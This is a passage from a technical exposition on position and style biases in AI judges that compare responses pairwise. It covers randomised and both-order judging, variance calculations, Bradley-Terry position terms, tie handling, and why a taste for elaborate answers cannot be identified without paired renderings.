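*The Silent Judge* (2025) tested a more explicit clue by attaching labels to the responses. On LitBench, a set of creative-writing comparisons, GPT-4o chose the first response 16 percentage points more often when it was labelled new (2025) and the other old (1950) than when the labels were reversed. The difference for a Gemini model was 4 points. Reading the judges' explanations would not have revealed the problem, because they never mentioned the labels. A stray phrase is a subtler clue than a date, so its effect could be smaller.

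Trials use blinding to keep this kind of information from the people who assess the results, and the medical evidence for blinding is stronger than the evidence for concealment. Wang and colleagues found that when assessors of subjective outcomes knew which treatment a patient had received, the odds ratio was exaggerated by 31% (multiplied by 0.69). They rated their certainty in this finding as high.

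The best protection is to generate each candidate in a separate session, so that neither text can refer to the other. Evaluators can also search the candidates for such references and remove model names, draft numbers and dates that are not part of the answer. Li and colleagues checked automatically that their judges were never given the model names or the correct answers. If a search finds a revealing phrase, the evaluator should edit the answer or drop the pair before drawing the order, because the order could otherwise influence which pairs remain.

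## One shuffled verdict and the average of many

The judge sees each pair in one particular order, so its position bias acts on each individual verdict even if the shuffle is uniform, nobody could foresee the orders, and the log accounts for every failed call. Over many comparisons, the bias helps each candidate about equally often, so it mostly cancels in the average.

### An evaluator that learned to prefer the first reply

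*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects two earlier versions of the same study, and one of the main corrections concerns presentation order. The study tested whether a language model's internal activity, as it reads two replies to the same request, shows which reply a person preferred. The replies came from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which people chose between two endings to a conversation.

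Kirin trained a small evaluator on 50,000 of these pairs. It takes the model's internal activity as input and outputs a positive score if the first reply seems better and a negative score if the second does. The training program swapped the replies at random, so their position did not help predict the right answer.

The first version reported that the evaluator picked the preferred reply in 95.2% of test pairs, but the test always put that reply first. When Kirin repeated the test on all 8,552 pairs, the evaluator scored 94.9% with the preferred reply first and 19.2% with it second. A test in random order would have given the average of the two, about 57%.

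These figures imply that the evaluator was right in both orders on about 19% of pairs and wrong in both on 5%. On almost all of the remaining 76%, it picked whichever reply came first.

### Content and order in a score

The evaluator's scores contain more information than its choices. Suppose it gives +1.7 when X comes first and +0.9 when Y comes first. Both scores are positive, so it picks the first reply each time, but it does so more strongly when that reply is X. Kirin splits the two scores into an order part and a content part:

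order part = (1.7 + 0.9) / 2 = 1.3

content part = (1.7 − 0.9) / 2 = 0.4

The order part is what the evaluator adds for the first position, and the content part is its preference for X. With X first, the score is 1.3 + 0.4. With Y first, it is 1.3 − 0.4. The calculation is the same as in the Bradley-Terry example, which recovered the score difference and b from two log-odds, except that here every pair has its own order part.

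Across the test pairs, the order part was on average 1.5 times as large as the content part. Using the content part alone, the evaluator picked the preferred reply 64.7% of the time, compared with about 57% for a single verdict in random order.

That improvement came from the sizes of the scores, which pointed to the preferred reply in about 60% of the pairs where the evaluator chose a different reply in each order. Counting only the verdicts from both orders would have left accuracy at 57%. The evaluator chose the preferred reply twice on 19% of pairs and split its verdicts on 76%, and half credit for the split pairs adds 38 points.

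The first version checked for order effects. Kirin swapped the replies in 100 pairs, and the scores from the two orders had a correlation of −0.94. This shows the evaluator responds to content, but the correlation cannot detect a constant bonus for the first position, because adding the same number to every score leaves it unchanged.

Because of the bonus, the first version also wrongly reported that accuracy peaked after the second pass through the training data and then collapsed, and that the learning-rate schedule had ended training at the right moment. Kirin's new measurements correct this account.

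| Training pass | Preferred reply first | Random order | Scores from both orders combined | Average order part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 61.4% | 63.7% | +0.53 |
| 2 | 94.9% | 57.1% | 64.7% | +1.26 |
| 3 | 88.6% | 61.1% | 65.0% | +0.83 |
| 4 | 67.0% | 65.1% | 65.3% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 63.0% | 65.1% | 65.3% | −0.12 |

The evaluator's ability to judge content improved slightly and then levelled off, while its preference for the first reply rose and then fell. The random-order column is lowest where that preference is strongest. A shuffled test would therefore have avoided the false 95% but understated what the evaluator had learned.

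Random swaps in training make favouring a position wrong as often as it is right, so they should not leave a network with a lasting position bias. This evaluator still developed one during training, but more training removed it. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) reports a similar trend in AI judges, whose verdicts became steadily more consistent across orders as they trained on more data.

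In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) train a judge on both orders of each pair together. Standard reinforcement learning treats the two orders as unrelated questions, but their method compares the judge's responses across both orders as well as within each, so a response that succeeds only because of the order scores poorly against the rest.

### How the bias shrinks with more comparisons

As before, let p be the order-averaged preference for candidate X, which wins with probability p + β when it comes first and p − β when it comes second. If a fair coin sets the order each time, X will rarely come first in exactly half of N comparisons. The leftover imbalance shifts its win rate by

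β × (share of comparisons with X first − share with X second)

The difference between the two shares averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√N. The shift therefore has a standard deviation of β/√N.

For the judge who picks X 80% of the time when X is first and 35% when X is second, β is 22.5 percentage points. The typical shift is about 0.2 points over 10,000 comparisons, 2.25 points over 100, and the full 22.5 points for a single comparison.

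More comparisons make the average more precise but don't improve the individual verdicts. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested several judges on an instruction-following benchmark with the answers in their original order, with every pair reversed, and with each pair reversed at random. One judge, RRM-7B, scored 75.8% in one fixed order and 29.6% in the other, so its expected score in random order is 52.7%. A large shuffled test would measure that 52.7% accurately, but each verdict would still be little better than a coin toss. The paper's own judge, trained with randomly ordered answers, gave stable results in every order.

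Which number matters depends on how the verdicts are used. A leaderboard needs only the average, but when an application asks a judge which of four drafts to send to a user, that particular verdict has to be right.

### Random order or both orders

An evaluator limited to N calls to the judge could use them on N questions, each in a random order, or on N/2 questions, each in both orders. Both methods estimate the same p, so the method whose estimate varies less by chance is better.

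For an outcome that is either a win or a loss, the variance is the chance of a win times the chance of a loss. In random order, X wins each comparison with probability p, so the variance of its win rate is

p(1 − p) / N

Judging both orders fixes the number of times X comes first, so only the variation within each order remains. For the 80% and 35% judge, the variances are 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.160 and 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.228, which average 0.194. In random order the figure is 0.575 × 0.425 = 0.244. The difference is 0.225², or β². If all the pairs are alike, and if the judge's verdicts are independent of each other, the variance with both orders is

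(p(1 − p) − β²) / N

For this judge, 1,000 calls in both orders are as precise as about 1,260 in random order. Feng and colleagues derive the same β² saving for groups of four votes, two in each order.

Real questions are not all alike. X may be much better on some and worse on others, and judging both orders covers only half as many of them. If the order-averaged preference varies from question to question with standard deviation τ, and the evaluator picks the questions at random from a large supply, the variance with both orders becomes

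(p(1 − p) + τ² − β²) / N

where β² is now the average squared bias. The variance in random order is still p(1 − p)/N. Both orders are therefore better only if β is larger than τ. Otherwise the evaluator learns more from a new question than from a second look at an old one.

The table gives the standard deviation of X's win rate, in percentage points, for 1,000 calls. In the middle column, every question is like the 80% and 35% example. In the last column, X's order-averaged preference is 85% on half the questions and 35% on the other half, and β is 10 points on every question.

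| Use of 1,000 calls | All questions alike | Mixed questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, with a coin flip for each order | 1.56 | 1.55 |
| 1,000 questions, with X first in exactly half | 1.39 | 1.52 |
| 500 questions, each in both orders | 1.39 | 1.71 |

The middle row improves on coin flips by removing the imbalance they leave, without any extra calls. The evaluator writes a list with 500 entries for "X first" and 500 for "Y first", applies a Fisher-Yates shuffle and assigns one entry to each question. The one drawback is that anyone who has seen the earlier orders can predict the last few, so the questions must be final before the judging starts.

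Many benchmarks have a fixed set of questions, such as the 80 in MT-Bench. If the evaluator can make two calls to the judge for each question, using both orders is never worse than choosing the order at random each time, because random choice would repeat the same order half the time. Adding a new question also requires more than another call to the judge, since both candidates have to answer it first.

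Exact balance usually reduces variance modestly. In Li and Ding's simulations, the Williams design removed about a tenth of the variance in the comparison between the best item and a rival, even for the judge it helped. Most of that judge's position effect was at the first position, so the benefit shrinks as the list grows. Balance can reduce variance more when the differences being balanced are larger. *CyclicJudge* (2026) applied the idea to the choice of judge instead of the order. With five calls per task, rotating through a panel of AI judges reduced the variance of the scores by 27% to 40% compared with picking judges at random.

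### Several orders for one decision

When each decision matters, the extra calls have to repeat the same question. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* measured how many repeats are useful. It varied the order of the scores a judge can pick from, usually 1 to 5. When judging news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last score on the list 31% of the time and the first 12% of the time, although each score appeared equally often in every position. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias.

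The experiment gave each judge ten calls per text and compared the averaged scores with human ratings. Ten random orders did about as well as ten balanced ones, but repeating the usual order ten times produced only 8% of the improvement from the ten balanced orders. Three of the balanced orders produced 70% of that improvement, and five produced 87%.

Simple arithmetic predicts nearly the same figures. If the errors in different orders are unrelated, averaging k orders removes a share of 1 − 1/k of the variance that order causes, so each further order removes less than the one before. The share is 67% for three orders, 80% for five and 90% for ten. Three orders should therefore remove 74% as much variance as ten, and five should remove 89% as much.

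Averaging did not always improve agreement with human ratings. Balanced orders gave a detectably higher correlation with those ratings than the repeated order in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mainly for strongly biased judges. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation rose by about 0.08 on both datasets. For Qwen3.5-9B, it rose by 0.05 on news summaries but did not detectably change on short stories. Averaging brings a score closer to the one the judge typically gives, which may not be the right target.

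Order affected choices more than correlations. On tasks with four candidate texts, replacing the usual order of scores with the balanced average changed the top-scoring text on 15% to 41% of prompts. Even GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, changed its top choice on at least 21%. Some of these changes may come from ties, because repeating one order at temperature zero gives mostly whole-number scores, so several of the four texts can easily share the top score.

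When a judge scores several qualities in one call, such as coherence and fluency, the order of the qualities can also affect the scores. Moving a quality to a different place in the list shifted its average score by up to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Shuffling the possible scores doesn't correct this, so the evaluator has to shuffle the list of qualities as well.

*Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to choosing a single answer. For each of 300 questions from RewardBench 2, a judge had to pick the most factually reliable of four answers. It scored and ranked the answers seven times, seeing them in a different order each time, and a formula combined the results, with half the weight on the average score.

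| Calls per question | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One call in the original order | 86.0% | 86.3% |
| Seven calls in the original order | 86.0% | 86.7% |
| Three different orders | 89.3% | 87.0% |
| Seven different orders | 89.3% | 88.0% |
| Seven different orders, run three times | 91.3% | 89.7% |

The second row is the most informative control. It shows that extra calls in the same order brought almost no improvement. GPT-5.4's gain is fairly convincing. In the full version with 21 calls, the combined verdict corrected 21 of its errors and introduced 5 new ones (p = 0.0025). The evidence is weaker for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 17 corrections and 7 new errors (p = 0.064). With a single run of seven orders, Claude got only four more questions right than with seven calls in the original order.

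A weakness of the comparison is that the baseline used one order for each question, and a judge's accuracy in that order may be lower than its average over all orders. Some of the gain could come from avoiding an unlucky order, which a single shuffle would also do on average. The seven orders were also the same for every question, and seven orders cannot put each of four answers in each position equally often. Drawing new orders for each question would keep that imbalance from always favouring answers from the same place in the file.

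Changing the weights in the formula made little difference, so the benefit does not depend on a finely tuned rule. The combined verdict was still wrong on about 10% of questions, because calls to one judge tend to be wrong on the same questions. If the seven verdicts from a judge that is right 86% of the time erred independently, the majority would be wrong on fewer than 1%.

### Extra calls only where they are needed

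Making seven or ten calls for every question is wasteful if most questions are easy. In a Spotify study, *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025) used the judge's verdicts to decide when to stop. For comparison, they also asked three unnamed AI models to judge each pair 24 times, 12 in each order, and took the majority verdict. The pairs were search results or AI answers for which people had already given a preference.

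For nearly every pair, the judge gave the same verdict all 12 times in at least one of the two orders. The exceptions ranged from 0.7% to 6.3% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. The proposed explanation is that a judge's preference for a candidate and its preference for a position favour the same candidate in one order and different candidates in the other. If a judge prefers X and also prefers the first position, it will always choose X when X comes first. When Y comes first, the two preferences conflict and the verdict may vary.

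A program can therefore ask for a verdict in each order and stop if the same candidate wins both. If each wins once, it asks again in both orders, and continues until one candidate is ahead. Suppose the judge picks whichever candidate comes first in the first two rounds, then picks X in both orders in the third. X leads by four verdicts to two, and the program stops after six calls.

On average the procedure needed 81% fewer calls than the full 24 and was just as accurate. Judging each pair once in each order was less accurate. The number of calls varied from about 3 per pair to more than 9 for one model judging AI answers. A second version also asks the judge how confident it is and allows fewer rounds for pairs where the stated confidence suggests a clear preference. It saved 87% of the calls with a small loss of accuracy.

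The direction of the bias varied from pair to pair. On one dataset, one model favoured the first answer in 30% of pairs and the second in 33%, so its net bias was close to zero even though position affected almost two thirds of its decisions. No single adjustment to the whole dataset could have corrected those verdicts.

Stopping early is safe only if the judge gives a stable verdict for a given order. The study set the temperature to 0.1, which keeps verdicts nearly constant. The judge with chances of 80% and 35% does not give a stable verdict in either order. Because it stops at the first lead, the procedure would name X as the winner in about 68% of attempts and Y in 32%. A majority of 24 calls would favour X 73% of the time and Y 14%, with ties otherwise. An evaluator whose judge gives variable answers should require a larger lead before stopping.

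*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) applies a related principle to judges that give numerical scores. It divides a fixed number of calls to the judge unevenly, giving more to the answers whose scores vary most.

### When the two orders disagree

Evaluators who run the judge only once in each order must decide what to do when each candidate wins once. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues called such pairs ties and described this as the conservative approach. It protects against position bias, since a judge that always picks the first answer can never produce a winner. It is weaker against chance, because a judge that picks at random will choose the same candidate both times, and so name a winner, in half of all pairs.

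Calling these pairs ties doesn't distort a win rate as long as each tie counts as half a win. The judge that picks X 80% of the time in one order and 35% in the other picks X twice in 28% of swap tests, Y twice in 13%, and each once in the remaining 59%. Adding half of 59% to 28% gives 57.5%, the same as the average over the two orders. Leaving the ties out gives 28 / (28 + 13), or 68%, which makes X look considerably stronger.

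Leaving out ties can also make the judge seem to agree with people more often. The finding that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time comes from comparisons without ties. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of these. When Zheng, Chiang and colleagues included ties and counted inconsistent pairs as ties, there were over 50% more votes and agreement was 66%. Part of the drop is inevitable, because two judges choosing at random would agree half the time with two possible verdicts but only a third of the time with three.

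The larger problem is that "tie" suggests that the candidates are equally good. Feng and colleagues had Qwen3.6 judge each pair four times, twice in each order, at temperature zero. The votes split evenly in 929 cases, and in 905 of those, all four votes went to whichever candidate came first. Those 905 ties reflect a strong preference for the first position and give very little information about the candidates.

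Xu and colleagues instead interpret inconsistent verdicts as a sign that the judge is guessing, and their finding that inconsistency increased as tasks became harder fits that view. But a guessing judge would not have chosen the first candidate four times in a row in 905 of 929 cases. Guesses would also contain no information about quality, yet the scores from Kirin's evaluator favoured the right reply in about 60% of the pairs where its verdicts disagreed. In the Spotify study, further calls on inconsistent pairs also made the final verdicts more accurate. A tie after two calls often means only that the evaluator stopped before the judge's preference became clear.

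How this affects accuracy depends on how ties are handled. Feng and colleagues consider a judge that prefers the correct answer 60% of the time on average and votes four times, twice in each order. If the judge has no position bias, the correct answer wins a majority in 47.5% of cases. If β is 40 points, the judge always chooses the correct answer in one order and chooses it 20% of the time in the other, and the correct answer wins a majority in 36% of cases. The judge's average preference is the same, but its four votes are tied more often. If a coin flip settles the ties, the biased judge does better, with the correct answer winning in 68% of cases compared with 64.8% for the unbiased judge.

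When a program uses verdicts to select answers, ties can leave much of the selection to chance. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) found that the frequency of ties depends mostly on the answer format, such as yes or no or a score out of 100, and hardly at all on which model is the judge. It recommends that evaluators report how often ties occur, how they balanced the positions, and the estimated size of the position bias. They should also save both original verdicts and any scores, because a stored "tie" doesn't show whether the judge found the two answers equal or chose whichever came first both times.

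## What the average over orders measures

With a perfect shuffle and unlimited verdicts, a candidate's win rate converges to the order-averaged preference. For the judge who picks X 80% of the time when it comes first and 35% when it comes second, that is about 58%. But those two figures came from a model in which X leads by 0.4 in score, and that lead gives X a 60% chance of winning when the position term b is zero. The probability the model assigns with b removed is the *order-free preference*.

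The 58% and the 60% are different quantities, so more data will not bring one to the other. The difference is trivial in this example, but with a stronger bias it is large and can reverse a ranking.

### Why averaging shrinks a lead

Suppose X leads Y by 1.0 in log-odds, which is a 73% win rate without position bias, and the judge has b = 2. The log-odds that X wins are 3 when it comes first and −1 when it comes second, or 95% and 27% as probabilities. The average is 61%. The bias shifts the log-odds by 2 in either direction, but X gains only 22 percentage points from coming first and loses 46 from coming second, because a win rate of 73% has less room to rise than to fall.

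The table gives the averaged win rate for three judges, who would pick the first of two equally good answers 73%, 88% and 95% of the time.

| Order-free win rate | Average with b = 1 | Average with b = 2 | Average with b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 54% | 52% |
| 75% | 71% | 62% | 56% |
| 90% | 86% | 77% | 65% |

A lean towards the second position shrinks the lead just as much, so b = −2 gives the same averages as b = 2.

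Cai and colleagues prove that this happens whenever b is constant and not zero, unless the candidates are equally good. Their method, DIAL, combines many AI verdicts with a small number of human ones, and it removes b instead of averaging the two orders. The proof gives the exact amount of shrinkage. Let m be X's order-free margin, meaning its chance of winning minus its chance of losing. Let d be the judge's margin for the first position when two answers are equally good. Then

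averaged margin = m × (1 − d²) / (1 − m²d²)

In the example, m is 0.46 and d is 0.76, so the margin shrinks to 0.22, or 61% against 39%. Because the multiplier is always above zero, a margin can shrink but not change sign. The candidate with the higher score still wins more than half the time on average, however biased the judge is.

### Averages that no set of scores can fit

An evaluator who ranks many candidates needs to know the size of the lead in each pair as well as the winner. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that leads add up, so if X leads Y by 1 and Y leads Z by 1, X must lead Z by 2. After averaging over orders, the leads no longer add up this way, as the following example shows for the same three candidates and a judge with b = 2.

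| Pair | True lead | Order-free win rate | Averaged win rate | Log-odds of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 1 | 73% | 61% | 0.45 |
| Y against Z | 1 | 73% | 61% | 0.45 |
| X against Z | 2 | 88% | 74% | 1.05 |

The first two rows add up to 0.90, but the third is 1.05. Averaging shrinks small leads proportionally more than large ones, so no three scores can reproduce all three averages. Cai and colleagues prove that the same holds for any set of comparisons that includes three candidates who all meet each other, except for special combinations of scores, such as when two candidates are exactly equal.

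The misfit can be small. In the example, scores taken from the first two rows predict that X beats Z 71% of the time, while the true average is 74%. When leads are small, averaging multiplies all the log-odds by roughly the same number, 1 − d², and multiplying every score by the same number does not change the ranking.

If every candidate meets every other equally often and b is constant, position bias does not change the ranking. The better of two candidates has the higher averaged win rate against every opponent, so it also wins more in total.

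Sparser comparisons don't offer this protection. Suppose X's true lead over Z is 2.0, but the two are never compared directly, so the lead has to be inferred from comparisons of X with Y and Y with Z. A fourth candidate, W, is compared only with Z and has a true lead of 1.9 over it. A Bradley-Terry fit to the averages puts X 0.90 above Z and W 0.98 above Z, so W wrongly ranks above X. A direct comparison between X and W would reveal the mistake.

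### When the bias differs between pairs

So far this section has assumed that b is the same for every pair. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025), which deals with contests such as chess, criticises the standard models for assuming the same order effect at every level of player strength. Among AI judges, b can vary for many other reasons.

Suppose an evaluator compares two systems, P and Q, with the same baseline. The judge has no position bias when it compares P with the baseline but a strong bias when it compares Q with the baseline.

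| System | Score lead over baseline | b | Wins when first | Wins when second | Averaged win rate | Order-free win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Q | 1.2 | 2 | 96% | 31% | 64% | 77% |

Q has the larger lead but the lower averaged win rate. Even with perfectly balanced orders and a million comparisons, an evaluator would rank P higher, with a very narrow margin of error. A weaker bias could produce the same ranking, since any b above about 0.92 for Q puts P ahead. A judge with a b of about 0.92 picks the first of two equal answers 72% of the time.

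Gaps of this size between tasks occur. Zhang and colleagues estimated a position term of about −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on news summaries, a strong lean towards the second summary. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, fitted the same judge on short factual answers and found b = 0.05, almost no lean. Using different judges for P and Q could also cause the reversal. Across the 21 judges that Cai and colleagues tested, b varied widely in size and direction.

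Position matters most when candidates are close in quality, but closeness alone cannot reverse P and Q. If b depended only on the gap in quality and fell as the gap grew, Q would have the larger lead and the smaller bias, and both would raise its average. The reversal can happen only if b depends on something else, such as the topic or the format of the answers.

Closeness does make indirect comparisons worse. In the four-candidate example, suppose b is 2 for the pairs that are one point apart but only 1 for W and Z, which are further apart. W then appears to lead Z by 1.58, while X still appears to lead by 0.90.

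Cai and colleagues simulated a position bias, b, that varied from pair to pair, although their method assumed it was constant. As the standard deviation of b rose from 0 to 1, the agreement between the estimated ranking and the true one fell slightly, from 0.978 to 0.932 on a scale where 1 is perfect. However, the simulation drew the variation at random for each pair, so much of it would cancel over a candidate's many opponents, unlike a bias that affected one system the same way in every comparison.

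A low average bias doesn't guarantee a stable ranking either. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, balancing the order of the possible scores often changed the top choice of even the least biased judge. According to the paper, this happens because rankings depend on how much the bias varies between items, as well as on its average direction.

The same distortion can enter training. A reward model normally scores each answer separately and has no input for position, so it learns the averaged preferences from randomly ordered verdicts. In this example, it would score P's answers 1.0 above the baseline's and Q's only 0.56 above. An AI system trained on those rewards would move towards P's kind of answer. If b were constant and leads small, the rewards would all shrink by the same factor, and developers could compensate by giving the reward more weight in training, but that can't correct uneven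 shrinkage.

### Judges that seem less discerning than they are

Averaging can also make a judge look worse than it is. Analysts who combine several judges often estimate a *sensitivity* for each one, a number that multiplies the difference in scores. The higher the sensitivity, the more strongly the judge reacts to differences in quality, and a judge with zero sensitivity ignores them. *Who can we trust?* averages the probabilities from the two orders, then estimates an equivalent number for each judge and treats it as a measure of reliability.

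Liu and colleagues show that this penalises position bias even though the averages favour neither position. When two answers are close in quality, leaving out the position term multiplies a judge's apparent sensitivity by 1 − d², the same factor as before. A judge who picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time has d = 0.8, so that judge's apparent sensitivity is 36% of the true value.

In one dataset, averaging the two orders left Llama-4-Scout with 54% of the sensitivity estimated by a model with a position term, and gemma-3n-E4B with 71%. The median across 15 judges was 93%, so most judges lost little sensitivity.

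Liu and colleagues also tested the formula on questions they had set aside, where predicted and observed shrinkage correlated at 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker support than it appears, because when orders are balanced and leads are small, the ratio between a fit with a given b and a fit without one is algebraically close to 1 − d², whether or not real judges follow the model.

Their results on prediction are more informative. Adding a position term reduced the error in predicting verdicts on new questions by 14% to 23% across four datasets. On three of the four, it changed which three judges had the lowest sensitivities and might therefore be dropped. On MT-Bench, it moved GPT-4 above claude-v1 into first place, in agreement with human votes. Part of that change may come from some pairs appearing more often in one order than the other, an imbalance that can distort scores far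 more than averaging does.

A position term does not help with every judge. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first answer in more than 99% of its verdicts on swapped pairs, and its estimated sensitivity was still zero after the adjustment. Even a judge with d = 0.8 gives only about 36% as much information per verdict on a close pair as an unbiased judge of the same sensitivity. An evaluator with a limited budget may reasonably drop such a judge because each verdict gives less information, but this does not mean the judge cannot recognise a good answer.

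### Whether an order-free preference exists

Calling Q the better system assumes that the log-odds model is right. A judge has to read two answers in some order, so no experiment can directly observe a preference unaffected by order. The evaluator can observe only that Q wins 96% of the time when first and 31% when second. The swap-test calculation converts these rates into a lead of 1.2 and b = 2. But it would produce a lead and a b from any two win rates between 0% and 100%, so a perfect fit to one pair is no evidence that the model is right.

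Other models fit the same numbers equally well. The judge may pick the first answer regardless of content in some comparisons and choose on merit in the rest. For Q, the share of comparisons decided by position would then be 96% − 31% = 65%, and Q would win 31 of the remaining 35 percentage points, or 89%. A third possibility is that coming first adds a fixed number of percentage points and coming second subtracts the same number. In that case, the order-free preference is the average over the two orders.

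| Model of the position bias | X in the running example | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a fixed number of percentage points | 58% | 73% | 64% |
| Adds a fixed amount to the log-odds | 60% | 73% | 77% |
| Decides some comparisons by itself | 64% | 73% | 89% |

All three models fit every observed win rate exactly. They always give the same winner for a single pair, because each puts X above 50% if and only if X's win rates in the two orders sum to more than 100%. But they differ on whether P or Q is further ahead of the baseline, and that determines the ranking.

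*Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) notes that an order effect can be additive or multiplicative, and that Davidson and Beaver discussed the advantages of the multiplicative form in 1977. The model used here is multiplicative, because adding a constant to the log-odds is the same as multiplying the odds by a constant.

Data from many pairs can test a model in a way that data from one pair cannot. Ten candidates form 45 pairs and have 90 win rates, one for each order of each pair. A Bradley-Terry model with a single position term b has to fit all 90 using that term and nine score differences, so it could easily fail. The improvement that Liu and colleagues found on new questions is evidence that adding a position term improves predictions of verdicts. It does not settle which form the term should take, because all the models they compared put it on the log-odds scale.

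The order-averaged preference needs no such model, because the procedure defines it. It is the right quantity for predicting how often a judge will choose a system's answers when a program randomises the order. It is a poor measure of the gap between two systems if the bias differs between them. Reporting the win rate for each order separately takes no extra effort, and readers who saw 96% and 31% would learn that order had a large effect, which they could not tell from the 64% average.

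### Biases that travel with the candidate

Averaging and modelling both deal with a bias that favours whichever candidate is in a given position. Neither removes a content bias, such as a preference for long or heavily formatted answers, because it favours the same candidate in either order.

Xu and colleagues built a test in which they knew the quality of every answer. Each answer gave an overview of the Moon in six statements, and its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. They added authoritative-sounding clauses with no factual content to about half of the answers, chosen almost independently of quality. Each set had 30 answers, exactly five of them entirely correct. The judges compared every pair in both orders, giving 870 verdicts per set, and the aim was to find the five correct answers.

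Ordinary win counts did badly with cheap judges. Llama-3.1-8B's top five included, on average, only half of the correct answers. Taking a majority vote over the two orders did not help the five judges that clearly favoured elaboration, which found an average of 61% of the correct answers with or without the vote.

The explanation is a short piece of algebra. Let q be an answer's quality, let x be 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, and let c be the judge's taste for elaboration. If A comes first,

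log-odds that A beats B = q(A) − q(B) + c × (x(A) − x(B)) + b

Xu and colleagues prove, for a close relative of this model, that win counts under random order converge on q + c × x, where q is quality, x is how elaborate the answer is, and c is the judge's taste for elaboration. Suppose A is terse with a quality of 1.0, B is elaborate with a quality of 0.5, and c is 1. The judge treats them as worth 1.0 and 1.5, so B wins most of the comparisons in a shuffled test, and further comparisons only make the wrong result more certain.

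When two answers had the same content, GPT-4o-mini always chose the more elaborate one, and always chose the one with Markdown formatting. It marked down obvious padding, so length alone does not explain these choices. It seems to have favoured answers that looked substantial.

### Why varying the order cannot reveal the taste

The swap test estimates b, but the verdicts in the example are not enough to estimate c, because several explanations fit them equally well.

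| Quality of A (terse) | Quality of B (elaborate) | Taste for elaboration, c | B's apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 2.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the judge has a bias that makes the worse answer win. In the second it has no bias, and in the third it dislikes elaboration but B is good enough to win anyway. All three rows predict the same verdicts in both orders. With any number of answers, adding an amount to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting the same amount from c changes no prediction.

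Position differs from elaboration because it varies while the candidate stays the same. When A moves from first place to second, its quality and style stay fixed and only the sign of b changes, so the difference between the two results must come from b. Elaboration is fixed for each candidate. B is elaborate in every comparison, so its quality score can include the effect of the judge's taste for elaboration.

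Xu and colleagues found that the data do not determine c. They varied c from one point below its estimate to one point above, refitted the quality scores each time, and recorded how much the fit changed in nats. A difference of one nat means that the data are about 2.7 times as probable under one value of c as under another. The difference was 0.0000 nats in all 48 sets of answers, and it remained 0.0000 when the number of comparisons grew 26-fold.

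Xu and colleagues acknowledge that statisticians have long known of this kind of problem, but they object when people publish "debiased" scores for AI judges as if the data had determined the size of the bias.

### Showing the same content in two styles

The remedy is to make elaboration vary while the content stays the same. The evaluator prepares a terse and an elaborate version of each answer and gives both versions one shared quality score. When the judge compares the two versions, the quality scores cancel:

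elaborate version first: log-odds that it wins = c + b

elaborate version second: log-odds that it wins = c − b

If the elaborate version wins 88% of the time when shown first and 73% when shown second, its log-odds of winning are about 2 and 1. Half their sum gives the taste for elaboration, c = 1.5, and half their difference gives the position bias, b = 0.5. The swap test uses the same arithmetic, with the score difference in place of the taste for elaboration.

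Xu and colleagues call this paired rendering and tested it with four open models as judges. The two rows below show two analyses of the same verdicts, the first with a separate quality score for each version and the second with one score shared by both.

| Number of distinct contents | 8 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about c with separate scores (nats) | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
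| Evidence about c with shared scores (nats) | 10.8 | 30.8 | 75.3 | 172.7 |

With separate scores, extra data add nothing. With shared scores, even the smallest test gives clear evidence, and larger tests give more.

Giving both versions the same score assumes they are equally good. This holds for the Moon answers because the added clauses contain no facts. But a real rewrite could make an explanation clearer or drop a useful detail, and the calculation would then count a legitimate preference as bias. People would have to check that the versions are equally good before trusting c.

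A judge's preference for models from its own family causes a similar problem. Liu and colleagues give an example with two model families, each supplying one candidate and one judge, in which both judges split their verdicts evenly. This could happen because the candidates are equally good and the judges are fair. It could also happen because the first candidate is better by one point, but the first judge is too harsh on its own family and the second is too generous to its own. A judge from a third family can distinguish the two cases if it shares the others' view of quality and has the same sensitivity. It would split its verdicts evenly in the first case and choose the first candidate 73% of the time in the second.

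### When a correction helps

Most existing sets of verdicts don't contain paired versions, but an analyst can still correct for elaboration by assuming that it is unrelated to quality. If elaborate answers appear 1.5 points better than terse ones on average, the analyst treats nearly all of that difference as bias and subtracts it. Xu and colleagues applied this correction to fifteen judges' verdicts on the Moon answers. For eight of those judges, the table gives the share of the five correct answers that ended up in the top five.

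| Judge | b | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 | 50% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | −1.30 | 60% | 87% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 1.08 | 64% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.84 | 56% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-chat | −2.40 | 80% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.05 | 93% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.95 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.42 | 100% | 100% |

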